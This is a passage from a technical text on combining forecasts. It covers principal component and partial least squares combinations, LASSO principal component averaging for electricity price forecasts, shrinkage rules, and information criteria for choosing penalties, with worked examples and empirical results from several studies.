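to the expected squared error. When the noise is large, the second part dominates, and it is simply the total squared error in the weights. Least squares is not the best way to keep that total small. With three or more weights, James-Stein shrinkage does better on average whatever the true weights are. (The version described earlier needed four forecasts because its weights had to sum to one, which leaves only N − 1 to estimate.) Clemen and Winkler, and later Diebold and Pauly, had justified shrinkage by prior beliefs about the weights. Chan and colleagues reach it without any prior, and the factor model also suggests the target, since forecasts with similar loadings should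 have similar weights.

In the model, the best weights are proportional to the loadings, and two forecasts with high loadings move together more than two with low loadings. A forecaster can therefore estimate the loadings from how the forecasts move together, and needs the outcomes only to estimate one number, the overall scale of the weights.

### The procedure

A combination by principal components, PCA(K), takes five steps:

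1. Put the past forecasts in a table with a row for each of the T periods and a column for each forecast. Subtract each column's average.
2. Compute the N × N covariance matrix of the columns and find its eigenvectors. Scale each one so that its squares sum to one, and keep the K with the largest eigenvalues (the factors by which the matrix rescales them). Write v(i,k) for entry i of eigenvector k.
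3. For each past period, compute the components F(k,t) = v(1,k) f(1,t) + … + v(N,k) f(N,t).
4. Regress the past outcomes on a constant and the K components by least squares. Call the slopes c(1) to c(K).
5. Subtract the same column averages from today's forecasts, compute today's components with the same v(i,k), and apply the constant and slopes.

Chan and colleagues use average products instead of covariances in step 2, so they skip the centring.

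Under the factor model, the first component is the useful one. The covariance between forecasts i and j is σμ²ℓ(i)ℓ(j), plus σu² if i = j. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the column of loadings returns the same column, scaled by σμ²(ℓ(1)² + … + ℓ(N)²) + σu². That is the largest eigenvalue, and all the others equal σu². The first eigenvector is therefore proportional to the loadings, and so to the best weights.

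The procedure never inverts the N × N matrix, so unlike least squares, it still works when N exceeds T or when two forecasts are identical, as can happen in pools built from one model on many calibration windows.

### Three equally correlated forecasts

Take three forecasts, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9 between any two. Every row of the covariance matrix sums to 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8, so a column of ones is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.8. The other two eigenvalues are 0.1 each. The first component thus captures 2.8/3, or 93%, of the variation in the pool. Scaled so that its squares sum to one, its eigenvector is (0.577, 0.577, 0.577), and the component is

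0.577 × (f(1,t) + f(2,t) + f(3,t)) = 1.732 × the simple average.

PCA(1) gives the simple average with a constant and slope added. These can correct an average that runs too high or exaggerates every movement, but both have to be estimated. Huang and Lee (2010), in *To Combine Forecasts or to Combine Information?*, treat the simple average as a one-component combination whose loadings are fixed rather than estimated.

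The other two eigenvalues are equal, and any column that sums to zero is an eigenvector for them. The second component could therefore be the difference between the first two forecasts, or the difference between the third and the average of the first two. In a real sample, sampling variation determines which one the forecaster gets.

The combination is still a weighted sum of the original forecasts. As Lee, in *Combining Forecasts with Many Predictors*, sets out, the weights are the eigenvectors multiplied by the slopes:

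w(i) = c(1) v(i,1) + … + c(K) v(i,K).

Suppose the second eigenvector is (0.707, −0.707, 0) and the slopes are 0.55 and 0.30. The first component gives every forecast a weight of 0.32. The second adds 0.21 to the first forecast's weight and subtracts 0.21 from the second's, so the final weights are 0.53, 0.11 and 0.32. With positively correlated forecasts, the entries of the first eigenvector all have the same sign, so negative weights usually appear only from the second component on. When K = N, the result is the same as least squares on all the forecasts, because the components contain all the information in the pool.

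### Simulations from the factor model

Chan and colleagues tested the methods on data simulated from the factor model. In each of 10,000 repetitions, they drew 100 or 200 periods to estimate the weights and another 10 to score them, using pools of 2 to 50 forecasts. They varied the size of the loadings, let the loadings drift over time in some settings and added occasional large outliers in others. The table gives the MSFE for 20 forecasts and 100 periods, as a multiple of the variance of the unforeseeable shock. A perfect forecast of the signal would score 1.

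| Setting | Best possible weights | Simple average | Least squares | Ridge toward equal weights | First component | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All loadings equal 1 | 1.047 | 1.050 | 1.307 | 1.076 | 1.059 | 1.072 |
| Loadings average 0.6 | 1.118 | 1.208 | 1.405 | 1.167 | 1.132 | 1.232 |
| Loadings drift over time | 1.025 | 1.102 | 1.352 | 1.088 | 1.060 | 1.151 |
| 5% of the noise terms are outliers | 1.100 | 1.110 | 1.427 | 1.139 | 1.110 | 1.082 |

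The first component had the lowest error more often than any other method and was always close to the lowest. Its advantage was largest when the forecasts understated the signal, because the component regression corrects the scale. If loadings average 0.6, the simple average understates every movement by 40%, and shrinking toward weights of 1/N moves the combined forecast toward the same error.

When all loadings were 1 and the pool had at least ten forecasts, the simple average was slightly better because it requires no estimation. The median, which ignores extreme forecasts, was best when there were many outliers and at least five forecasts. James-Stein shrinkage scored 1.082 in the first setting, far better than least squares but worse than the strongest ridge.

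With all loadings at 1, the error of least squares fell from 1.368 with two forecasts to 1.218 with ten, then rose to 1.476 with thirty. More forecasts average out more noise, but estimating a weight for each one adds error. Without the sum-to-one constraint, estimating N weights multiplies the expected squared error by (T − 1)/(T − N − 1), which is 99/69 = 1.43 for thirty forecasts and 100 periods. The best possible weights would have an error of about 1.03, so theory predicts about 1.48 for thirty forecasts, close to the 1.476 above.

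The simulations favour the component method because most of the artificial data come from exactly the model that justifies it. Even in the settings with drifting loadings, the data contain a single signal.

### The test on 215 economic series

Chan and colleagues then turned to 215 monthly United States series, most of them running from 1959 to 1996. For each series they had forecasts from 49 automatic methods that used only the series' own past values, including autoregressions, exponential smoothing and small neural networks. They re-estimated the methods every month and forecast 1, 6 and 12 months ahead, which produced about 9.85 million forecasts. They also capped any predicted change at the largest change in the series' history, to imitate a person stepping in when a method goes badly wrong.

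The table shows the average squared error relative to an autoregression on the last four months. The ridge penalty shrinks weights toward equality.

| Method | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.946 | 0.874 | 0.775 |
| Average without the top and bottom 10% | 0.950 | 0.880 | 0.786 |
| Median | 0.959 | 0.894 | 0.807 |
| Ridge, heavy penalty | 0.966 | 0.934 | 0.868 |
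| One component | 0.975 | 0.978 | 1.014 |
| Two components | 0.977 | 1.007 | 1.048 |
| Single method with the best record so far | 1.010 | 1.016 | 0.987 |
| Ridge, almost no penalty (close to least squares) | 1.805 | 2.025 | 1.865 |

The simple average was the most accurate method six and twelve months ahead, with the trimmed average close behind. Twelve months ahead, its error was 10% below that of the best of the 49 methods, which can be identified only in hindsight. Using one principal component was far better than near-least-squares weights but worse than the simple average at every horizon, and twelve months ahead it was also worse than following the method with the best record.

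Outliers also make principal component forecasts less accurate. Without the cap on predicted changes, the one-month-ahead error of the one-component forecast rose to 1.80. The error was above 2 for the simple average but stayed at 0.953 for an average that dropped the top and bottom 20% of forecasts.

Chan and colleagues say they cannot explain why the method that was most often the best in the simulations was among the worst here. One possibility is that the quality of individual forecasts changes over time, but the component did well in the simulations with drifting loadings. Another is that the noise in different forecasts is strongly correlated, in which case the total squared error in the weights is a poor guide to accuracy and the argument for shrinkage and components is weaker. They also note that Guerard and Clemen found something similar in 1989, when the simple average beat a method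 closely related to principal components on forecasts of United States GDP.

The theory assumes a series that fluctuates around a fixed average, but the test used levels or logarithms, many of which trend upward. This mismatch may also have contributed, because a small error in the estimated slope matters more the further a series moves from its past average, and the simple average doesn't estimate a slope.

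### Components that ignore the outcome

Principal components summarise whatever varies most in the pool, and a forecast can vary a lot because it is noisy. Suppose three forecasts each have a loading of 1 on a signal with variance 1, and their noise variances are 0.5, 0.5 and 2. The best weights are inversely proportional to the noise variances, so the third forecast should get a quarter of the weight of each of the others. The first component instead gives it 1.69 times the weight of each, because it has the highest variance.

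The best weights have an expected squared error of 0.18, excluding the unforeseeable shock. The first component has an error of 0.33 even with a perfectly estimated slope, about the same as the simple average. Dividing each forecast by its standard deviation before extracting components lowers the error to 0.20 in this example, but it would increase the error if the third forecast varied more because it had a higher loading.

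Partial least squares uses the outcome to choose the summary series. Its first component weights each forecast by that forecast's past covariance with the outcome. To get the second, the forecaster regresses the outcome and every forecast on the first component and repeats the calculation with the residuals. In the example above, all three forecasts have the same covariance with the outcome, so the first component is proportional to the simple average. With the right slope, its error is 0.25, lower than the 0.33 from principal components but well above the error from the best weights. If the noise variances were equal and only the loadings differed, both methods would find the best weights.

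Poncela, Rodríguez and colleagues (2011), in *Forecast combination through dimension reduction techniques*, tested principal components and partial least squares on forecasts of six economic indicators from the United States Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1991 to 2008. They also tested factor analysis, which estimates the noise variance of each forecast separately, and sliced inverse regression, which, like partial least squares, uses the outcome to choose its summaries of the forecasts. Partial least squares, principal components and factor analysis performed similarly and beat the benchmarks, which were the simple average and combinations by least squares. Sliced inverse regression did either very well or very badly.

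So on this survey, using the outcome to choose the summaries added little. That is plausible because professional forecasters all try to predict the same quantity and their forecasts share one strong common movement. The choice of method matters more when the common movement is weak. *Revisiting Useful Approaches to Data-Rich Macroeconomic Forecasting* reports that partial least squares then outperforms principal components, although its evidence comes from economic predictors, not forecasts.

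Poncela-Blanco and Poncela (2021), in *Improving Wind Power Forecasts*, applied the approach to eight forecasts of a wind farm's output up to 36 hours ahead. They prefer summaries of the forecasts to weights based on past errors because, at long horizons, the latest known errors contain little information about the hour to be forecast. They describe the resulting mean squared errors as competitive.

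### Components of forecasts or components of predictors

Huang and Lee argue that even with the underlying data, it is better to forecast from each predictor first and extract components from those forecasts than to extract them directly from the predictors. A forecast based on a single predictor x(i,t) is a constant plus b(i)x(i,t), where b(i) is the estimated slope. If the predictor has been useless, b(i) is near zero, so the forecast hardly moves and has almost no influence on the components. The first-stage regressions therefore take the outcome into account before the components are extracted, which partly answers the objection that principal components ignore it. This does not apply to survey forecasts, which may vary for reasons that don't help predict the outcome.

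Huang and Lee tested the argument on the equity premium, using data from 1927 to 2003 and 12 predictors such as the dividend-price ratio, interest rates and inflation. The table gives the one-period-ahead MSFE relative to that of a forecast equal to the past average premium, for test periods starting in 1969. The last row uses the K selected by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which weighs the regression's fit against its number of coefficients.

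| Components used | Monthly, of forecasts | Monthly, of predictors | Annual, of forecasts | Annual, of predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 1.003 | 1.034 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 1.006 | 0.938 | 1.060 |
| 3 | 0.991 | 1.067 | 1.051 | 1.375 |
| Number chosen by AIC | 1.043 | 1.014 | 4.626 | 1.907 |

Components extracted from forecasts did better than components extracted from the predictors in all six comparisons using one to three components, and in the corresponding six for test periods starting in 1980. But twelve months ahead, with tests starting in 1969, one or two components of the predictors were slightly more accurate. The simple average of the 12 forecasts scored 0.982 on the monthly data and 0.910 on the annual data. Only the two-component rule on monthly data beat it, and only slightly.

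In *Using the Entire Yield Curve in Forecasting Output and Inflation*, Hillebrand, Huang and colleagues (2018) used interest rates at many maturities to forecast monthly output growth and inflation in the United States. Principal components of the forecasts did substantially better than principal components of the interest rates, especially at longer horizons.

### What each extra component costs

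The last row of the table above shows how much extra components can increase forecast error. On the annual data, AIC selected an average of about ten of the twelve components of the forecasts, and the squared error was more than four times that of the past average. The forecaster had 42 years of data and needed some of them to produce the first forecasts.

If the components are treated as given, the errors are well behaved and there is no constant, estimating K slopes adds as much expected squared error as estimating K unconstrained weights. With 40 past quarters, estimation multiplies the expected squared error by 1.03 for one component, 1.15 for five and 2.05 for twenty. Each component adds about the same estimation error whether it captures 93% of the variation in the pool or 0.1%, so a later component is worth keeping only if it predicts the outcome well enough to offset that error. In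 Chan and colleagues' test, adding the second component raised the error at all three horizons.

One component is not always enough. Chan and colleagues' single factor makes sense for forecasts that share the same information, but Huang and Lee's forecasts each use a different predictor, so they tried up to three components. Qian and colleagues' example with x1 and x2 is the extreme case, because the two forecasts have no common signal and a single component can miss half of the predictable part. LASSO principal component averaging (LPCA) extracts many components and uses a penalty to select among them, instead of fixing K in advance.

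Lee argues that principal components should outperform the simple average in very large pools, because weights of 1/N give good models almost no influence. But small weights do little harm when the models' errors average out, as Elliott's analysis implied, so Lee's argument is stronger when many of the models are poor in the same way.

### Eigenvector weights

Eigenvectors can also supply the weights directly, without a regression on components. Let M be the matrix of average products of past forecast errors. The usual optimal weight vector w minimises w'Mw, with the weights summing to one. Hsiao and Wan (2014), in *Is there an optimal forecast combination?*, consider a simple eigenvector approach. It belongs to a family that, as Zou and colleagues note, instead restricts the length of the weight vector, so that the squared weights sum to one. The candidate solutions are the eigenvectors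 of M. The forecaster rescales each so that its weights sum to one and keeps the one with the lowest past squared error.

If every row of M has the same sum, the column of ones is an eigenvector. The entries of each other eigenvector can then be chosen to sum to zero, so these eigenvectors cannot be rescaled to sum to one, and the method gives the simple average. This is the case in which equal weights are optimal. In other cases the method can do badly. For two unbiased forecasts with uncorrelated errors and variances of 1 and 1.5, the eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the method puts all the weight on the better forecast. The resulting error variance is 1, compared with 0.625 for the simple average and 0.60 for the optimal weights.

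Hsiao and Wan also study two other versions of the eigenvector approach, one that corrects for average errors and one that trims the pool. They also consider a simple average with an estimated constant and scale, the combination PCA(1) gave for the three equally correlated forecasts. They derive conditions under which the eigenvector and regression approaches give the same results, and compare the methods on US output growth and the equity premium.

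## What happens when LASSO is applied to principal components?

PCA(K) keeps the first K components and drops the rest, so a forecaster who wants the fifteenth component must also estimate coefficients for the fourteen before it. LASSO principal component averaging (LPCA) removes that restriction by extracting more components than the combination is likely to need, then using LASSO to choose among them and shrink their coefficients. Uniejewski and Maciejowska developed LPCA for the 673 electricity price forecasts from different calibration windows. In earlier work with a colleague, they had used one to four components, and they saw the need to choose that number as the main weakness of that approach.

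### The algorithm

The method treats the hours of all days as one long series. For each day to be forecast:

1. For every hour t of the past 182 days and of the next day, compute the mean m(t) of the 673 forecasts and their standard deviation s(t), the spread.
2. Standardise every forecast as z(i,t) = (f(i,t) − m(t)) / s(t), and every past price as z(t) = (y(t) − m(t)) / s(t).
3. Extract the first 20 principal components, F(1,t) to F(20,t), from the standardised forecasts.
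4. On the past 182 days, choose a constant a and coefficients c(1) to c(20) that minimise the sum over t of [z(t) − a − c(1)F(1,t) − … − c(20)F(20,t)]² + λ(|c(1)| + … + |c(20)|).
5. For each hour of the next day, compute ẑ(t) = a + c(1)F(1,t) + … + c(20)F(20,t).
6. Undo the standardisation. The combined forecast is m(t) + s(t)ẑ(t).

Uniejewski and Maciejowska try 20 values of λ and pick one using an information criterion such as AIC. They call the method fully automated, although they chose the limit of 20 components themselves.

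The components in step 3 cover the next day as well as the past. This gives the forecaster no unfair advantage, because the step uses only forecasts, which are available before the prices. Treating the hours as one series also gives the regression 182 × 24 = 4,368 outcomes, instead of 182 for a single hour of the day. The outcomes then outnumber the forecasts, but the forecasts are still near-duplicates.

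Suppose there are only three windows, with forecasts of 46, 50 and 54 for one hour. The mean is 50 and the spread is 3.27, so the standardised forecasts are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the first eigenvector is (−0.707, 0, 0.707), the first component is 1.73. With a = 0, c(1) = 0.2 and the other coefficients at zero, ẑ is 0.346 and the combined forecast is 50 + 3.27 × 0.346 = 51.1.

### Why LASSO works better on uncorrelated inputs

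When inputs are uncorrelated, the soft-threshold rule gives the exact LASSO solution for each coefficient separately. The principal components used as inputs in LPCA are uncorrelated over the whole table, but only nearly so in the regression, which leaves out the next day because its prices are unknown. Those 24 hours are about half a percent of the rows, so the difference is small.

Applying LASSO to principal components can make the weights on similar forecasts more stable. In the LASSO section's example, λ = 8 gave two similar forecasts weights of 0.956 and 0, and small changes in the data could reverse them. The principal components of these forecasts are their sum and difference, each divided by √2, with sums of squares of 159 and 1. With the same λ, LASSO gives the sum a coefficient of 0.686 and the difference a coefficient of zero, so each forecast gets a weight of 0.485. Swapping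 the outcome's sums of products with the two forecasts, 80.5 and 79.5, leaves these weights unchanged.

The reason is that the two versions of LASSO penalise different things. Weights of 0.956 and 0 have the same sum of absolute values as weights of 0.478 and 0.478, so LASSO on the forecasts penalises them equally. The unequal weights become coefficients of 0.676 and 0.676 on the two components, while the equal weights become 0.676 and 0, so LASSO on the components penalises the equal weights half as much. Ridge regression gives the same penalty either way, because switching to components leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged.

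Uncorrelated inputs also make the computation faster. Coordinate descent keeps revising the weights of correlated forecasts, since each change to one weight affects the best value of the others. With uncorrelated components, it is practically finished after one cycle. Uniejewski and Maciejowska report that LASSO on all 673 forecasts took 900 times as much computing time as LPCA. Using 20 inputs instead of 673 reduces the work per cycle by a factor of about 34, so much of the remaining speedup probably comes from needing fewer cycles.

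Shrinkage seems to help even when the predictors aren't collinear, although *Driver Identification and PCA Augmented Selection Shrinkage Framework* (2025), which forecasts Nordic electricity prices, argues that near-collinearity is the fundamental reason for regularising. Uniejewski and Maciejowska used LASSO to select principal components, which are uncorrelated, and re-estimated their coefficients with least squares, and the gain from LPCA disappeared. Under ideal conditions, estimating 20 coefficients from 4,368 outcomes should raise the squared error by only about 0.5%, but price errors in neighbouring hours are correlated and the market changes, so the actual increase is probably much larger.

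### What a heavy penalty leads to

LASSO on the raw forecasts shrinks the combination toward zero, or toward the past average outcome if there is an unpenalised constant. LPCA behaves differently because of its standardisation. Uniejewski and Maciejowska do not derive this; the argument here is an addition to theirs, and it uses only the steps of their algorithm:

1. If λ is large enough, all 20 coefficients are zero, and ẑ(t) = a for every hour.
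2. The best constant is then the average of z(t) over the past 182 days, which measures how many spreads the price has typically been above or below the pool's mean.
3. Undoing the standardisation gives the forecast m(t) + a·s(t).

The limit is the simple average plus a constant *a* times the spread. If *a* is 0.1 and the spread is 3 euros, the limit is only 0.3 euros above the simple average. Consistent with this, LPCA with the heaviest of three preset penalties had the same MAE as the simple average in the American PJM market.

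LPCA and ordinary LASSO can give very different forecasts. Suppose prices have averaged 40 euros over the past 182 days and the 673 forecasts for tomorrow evening average 65. With a very heavy penalty, LASSO with a constant gives a forecast of 40, while LPCA gives about 65.

The same algebra shows what happens at lighter penalties. Multiplying z(i,t) by the spread gives back f(i,t) − m(t), the difference between a forecast and the simple average. The combined forecast is therefore

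m(t) + a·s(t) + sum over i of b(i) (f(i,t) − m(t)),

where b(i) = c(1)v(i,1) + … + c(20)v(i,20) and v(i,k) is entry i of eigenvector k. The weights therefore have the same form as in Lee and Lee's regression on differences from the simple average, and they sum to one for every λ. In the example with three windows, they are 0.192, 0.333 and 0.475. LPCA can drop components, but each component that remains involves nearly all the forecasts, so it hardly ever drops a forecast, unlike peLASSO.

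The components also have a different meaning from those in the last section, where the first component was close to a multiple of the simple average. In LPCA, step 2 has already removed the simple average, so the components describe how the forecasts differ from it, for example whether the short windows predict higher prices than the long ones. If the forecaster instead standardised each forecast over time, as is more common, the penalty would also apply to the general level of the forecasts, and a heavy penalty would bring the combined forecast back to the past average price.

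Dividing by the spread also limits the influence of turbulent hours in which the windows disagree, which is useful for prices with spikes. Step 4 minimises squared errors measured in spreads, so a miss of 6 euros counts as 9 when the spread is 2 and as 1 when it is 6. But an hour in which all 673 forecasts nearly agree and are all wrong can have a very large influence on the coefficients.

The term a·s(t) is of limited use in a point forecast, because differences between the windows' forecasts don't indicate whether the price will be higher or lower. It is more useful for forecasting a range. *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach* (2023) uses components of the same kind of pool in quantile regressions, which estimate the level that the price will stay below with a given probability. A term proportional to the spread can widen the predicted range there when the windows'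 forecasts differ.

### Each rule as a way of scaling coefficients

With uncorrelated components, many rules differ only in how much of each least-squares coefficient they keep. Stock and Watson (2012), in *Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors*, write the forecast as

ψ(1)ĉ(1)F(1,t) + ψ(2)ĉ(2)F(2,t) + …,

where ĉ(k) is the least-squares coefficient on component k and ψ(k) is a factor, usually between 0 and 1, which depends on the method. They assume components rescaled to the same variance, so that the coefficients are comparable. For the rules in question the factors are:

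- PCA(K) uses 1 for the first K components and 0 for the rest, whatever their coefficients are.
- Ridge regression on the forecasts uses S(k)/(S(k) + λ), where S(k) is the sum of squares of component k before rescaling. It damps the components with the least variance most.
- LASSO applies the soft-threshold rule, so its factor is 1 minus the threshold divided by the size of the coefficient, or 0 if that is negative.
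- A hard threshold, which Stock and Watson call a pretest, keeps a coefficient unchanged if it is large enough relative to its standard error and drops it otherwise.

Suppose four components have least-squares coefficients of 0.90, −0.05, 0.40 and 0.02, and both thresholds are 0.10. For ridge, suppose the components' sums of squares before rescaling are 100, 20, 5 and 1, and λ = 5.

| Rule | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
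|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| PCA(2) | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Ridge | 0.86 | −0.04 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| Hard threshold | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| LASSO | 0.80 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

PCA(2) keeps the nearly useless second component and drops the useful third. Ridge halves the third component's coefficient because that component varies little. LASSO selects both useful components but shrinks their coefficients.

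Which rule is best depends on how accurate the coefficient estimates are. If the least-squares coefficients were exactly right and the components had variance 1, PCA(2) would add 0.160 to the expected squared error, ridge 0.042 and LASSO 0.023. If the true value of the third coefficient were zero, PCA(2) would correctly drop it, and LASSO would add 0.09 by keeping it at 0.30. PCA's fixed order assumes that the patterns on which the forecasts differ most are also the ones that predict the outcome.

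Stock and Watson tested that assumption on 143 quarterly US series from 1960 to 2008. They used principal components of economic indicators, not of forecasts. Their benchmark used the first five components without shrinkage, while the alternatives shrank or selected among 50 components, with settings estimated from the past 100 quarters. The table shows each method's median RMSE relative to the benchmark for one-quarter-ahead forecasts from 1985 to 2008. Bagging averages hard-threshold estimates over many resampled datasets. Bayesian model averaging weights each coefficient by the probability that it belongs in the model.

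| Method | Median relative RMSE |
|---|---|
| Least squares on all 50 components | 1.110 |
| Hard threshold | 1.048 |
| Bagging | 1.022 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 1.014 |
| First five components | 1.000 |

The methods that shrink gradually did better than the hard threshold, but none beat the first five components for the typical series. Exceptions included inventories, where the median for Bayesian model averaging was 0.920. The study did not include LASSO, though LASSO's soft threshold is similar to the gradual methods.

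Later components are unlikely to help much in quarterly data, because with 100 quarters and 50 components it is hard to tell which coefficients differ from zero. This is much easier in LPCA, which has 4,368 hourly outcomes and 20 components, even allowing for the correlation between neighbouring hours.

### Selecting first and extracting components second

Jokubaitis, Celov and Leipus (2019), in *Sparse structures with LASSO through Principal Components*, also use LASSO before extracting the components. They run LASSO on all the inputs, extract components from the selected ones, and run LASSO again on the components. Like Huang and Lee's first-stage regressions, the first LASSO uses the outcome before the components are extracted.

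Their inputs were up to 2,400 monthly economic series, and they had to forecast each selected series before they could compute future components. Someone combining forecasts can skip that step because they already have the forecasts for the next period.

They tested the method on components of GDP, focusing mainly on US investment from 2005 to 2019. To isolate the effect of the principal components, they fixed the number of selected series and compared their method with relaxed LASSO, which keeps the same series but re-estimates their coefficients directly, with a lighter penalty. The table shows the RMSE for the current quarter and the next.

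| Series selected | Current quarter, with components | Current quarter, without | Next quarter, with components | Next quarter, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.44 | 1.49 |
| 30 | 1.08 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 1.50 |

For the next quarter, the components improved the forecasts in every row. The improvement was largest with 30 series, when the selected inputs were more likely to include closely related series, and it was statistically significant with 15 and 30 series. Two quarters ahead, the results were mixed, and with 10 series the components made the forecasts worse (1.63, compared with 1.57 without them).

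Jokubaitis and colleagues also describe a weakness that applies to LPCA. Every component mixes all the inputs, so if one useful input is unrelated to the others, its information is spread over many components, and LASSO has to keep all of them, along with their noise, to recover it. This would happen with a calibration window whose forecasts are good and unlike those from other windows. Jokubaitis and colleagues tried giving LASSO the original series as well as the components, but this made almost no difference for US investment.

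More recent work supports selecting inputs before estimating the components. *Supervised Factor-Augmented Matrix Regression with Weak Factors* (2026) argues that removing inputs that carry little of the common signal makes the estimated factors more accurate, because those inputs dilute the signal. For a pool of forecasts, this suggests that adding more members does not necessarily improve the components.

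Another option is to estimate the components and their coefficients together, as *Forecasting High Dimensional Time Series with Dynamic Dimension Reduction* (2025) does by minimising the prediction error with a LASSO penalty. The components then depend on the outcome from the start, but this loses the simple calculation that makes LPCA fast. *Factor-Augmented Machine Learning Panel Regressions* (2026) keeps the original predictors, penalises them individually and in groups, and adds factors for movements that many countries or firms share.

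### Adding components to the simple average

Lee and Lee, at the University of California, Riverside, start from the same place as LPCA, the difference between each forecast and the simple average. In an October 2025 version of their paper, they set out two extensions of their regression that add components. The first works as follows:

1. Extract up to two principal components from the differences.
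2. Regress the past errors of the simple average on these components.
3. Subtract from each difference the part that the components explain. What remains is the forecast's idiosyncratic part, which it does not share with the others.
4. Regress the remaining errors on the idiosyncratic parts, using adaptive LASSO, ridge or boosting (which builds up the coefficients in many small steps).
5. The combined forecast is the simple average plus the contributions of the components and the idiosyncratic parts.

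The separation is meant to fix the unreliable selection that Lee and Lee criticise in egalitarian LASSO. The idiosyncratic parts are much less correlated than the forecasts, so LASSO is more likely to pick the right ones.

The second extension uses supervised components instead of ordinary ones, in case the extra common movements are weak. The forecaster keeps only the differences that correlate strongly with the outcome, extracts one component from them, removes its influence from the outcome and all the differences, and repeats.

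The table shows one-month-ahead results with adaptive LASSO for the 119 forecasts of each United States series from the section on egalitarian weights. The numbers are MSFEs relative to the simple average.

| Added to the simple average | Personal income | Consumer prices | Consumption prices | Industrial production | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences only | 0.966 | 0.890 | 0.902 | 0.935 | 0.862 |
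| Ordinary components and idiosyncratic parts | 0.965 | 0.898 | 0.940 | 1.117 | 1.053 |
| Supervised components and idiosyncratic parts | 0.971 | 0.970 | 0.867 | 0.971 | 1.024 |

Across the three estimation methods, five series and three horizons, adding ordinary components lowered the error in 10 of 45 comparisons, and adding supervised components lowered it in 11. For unemployment, adding the components turned a 14% gain into a loss.

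The error from estimating the extra components, which is Lee and Lee's explanation, can hardly account for the whole loss. They estimated the weights using 480 months of data, and under the ideal conditions described earlier, two more coefficients would raise the expected squared error by about 0.4%. The relationship between the components and the outcome may have changed instead, since the first estimation window reaches back to around 1970 and the test covers the 2010s.

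The individual differences helped here, but LPCA uses only the components. This may be because each of the 119 forecasts uses its own economic variable, so it can contain information that no other has. Forecasts from neighbouring calibration windows, by contrast, are nearly the same, so a few components can describe almost everything that distinguishes them.

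## How are the penalty, the number of components and the window chosen?

Every rule described so far, except the simple average, has at least one setting that the user must choose. PCA(K) needs K, LASSO needs λ, peLASSO needs two penalties, and all of them need an averaging window, the stretch of past forecasts and outcomes that determines the weights. The fit inside that window can't be used to choose λ or K, because the squared errors there are always smallest with no penalty and every component included. The user instead needs to estimate the error in other periods. Information criteria do this by adding a term to the in-window error that grows with the number of coefficients, and cross-validation does it by measuring each candidate's error on data left out of the fit.

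### Information criteria

Let n be the number of outcomes in the regression, RSS the sum of squared errors, k the number of estimated coefficients and ln the natural logarithm. The three usual criteria are

- the Akaike information criterion, AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k,
- the Bayesian information criterion, BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n,
- the Hannan-Quinn criterion, HQC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k ln(ln n).

The user fits the combination at each candidate λ or K and keeps the one with the lowest value. For LASSO, k is the number of non-zero coefficients.

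The criteria differ only in how much they add for each coefficient. For the 4,368 hourly outcomes in the electricity price pool, AIC adds 2, BIC 8.4 and HQC 4.3. With 20 quarters, they add 2, 3.0 and 2.2. Suppose that on the hourly data a light penalty keeps 200 forecasts and a heavier one keeps 10, and that the light one has a 10% lower RSS. The lower RSS reduces each criterion by 460 points, while the 190 extra coefficients add 380 points under AIC, 808 under HQC and 1,593 under BIC, so only AIC selects the larger set.

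AIC's penalty of 2 per coefficient corrects for the noise that a regression fits along with the signal. If the errors are independent with variance σ², RSS understates the expected squared error on new outcomes by 2σ² per coefficient. Chetverikov (2024), in *Tuning parameter selection in econometrics*, describes an older criterion by Colin Mallows that makes this correction directly, by adding 2σ²k/n to the average squared error.

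Whether AIC's penalty of 2 per forecast is large enough depends on the errors. Suppose 673 forecasts are uncorrelated with one another and none of them helps predict the outcome. With a small enough λ, LASSO gives some of them a weight because they match past outcomes by chance. If the errors are independent over time, each forecast given a weight lowers n ln(RSS/n) by between 1 and 2 on average, depending on λ. Even AIC's penalty is larger than that, so AIC tends to choose a λ that drops them all.

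Hourly price errors are not independent. If both the errors and the forecasts have a correlation of 0.7 from one hour to the next, a chance match lasts for several hours, and the average reduction rises about 2.9-fold, to between 2.9 and 5.8. AIC's penalty is below that range, HQC's is inside it and BIC's is above it. In this example, AIC would keep more than two thirds of the useless forecasts, HQC at least a fifth and BIC practically none.

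Real forecasts from neighbouring calibration windows are nearly identical, but the regression can still overfit by putting a positive weight on one forecast and a negative weight on its neighbour to fit the difference between them. With 673 forecasts, there are hundreds of such differences. An information criterion with a low penalty per coefficient favours a small λ, which allows the large opposite weights needed to fit them. BIC did best in Uniejewski and Maciejowska's pooling tests.

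The same criteria can choose K for PCA(K). The user fits the regression with one component, then two, and so on. Selection can do less harm here because there are few candidates and their order is fixed.

### What counts as a coefficient

The flexibility of a fit is measured by its degrees of freedom, the sum over t of the covariance between the fitted value and the outcome, divided by σ². Least squares on k fixed inputs has k degrees of freedom. *On the "degrees of freedom" of the lasso* (2007) proves that the number of non-zero coefficients is an unbiased estimate of LASSO's degrees of freedom, which justifies using that number as k. LASSO uses the outcomes to choose forecasts, which on its own would make it fit more noise than a regression on the same number of forecasts fixed in advance, but according to *Degrees of freedom in lasso problems* (2011), the shrinkage of the weights offsets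 this.

Without LASSO's shrinkage, the number of selected variables understates the degrees of freedom. In a simulation in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014), best-subset selection followed by least squares kept just under 3 variables on average but used about 9 degrees of freedom. A user who selects forecasts with LASSO and then re-estimates their weights by least squares should therefore not use the number of selected forecasts as the degrees of freedom in BIC. Diebold and Shin's best-average rules estimate no weights, but choosing among 145,498 averages also fits noise.

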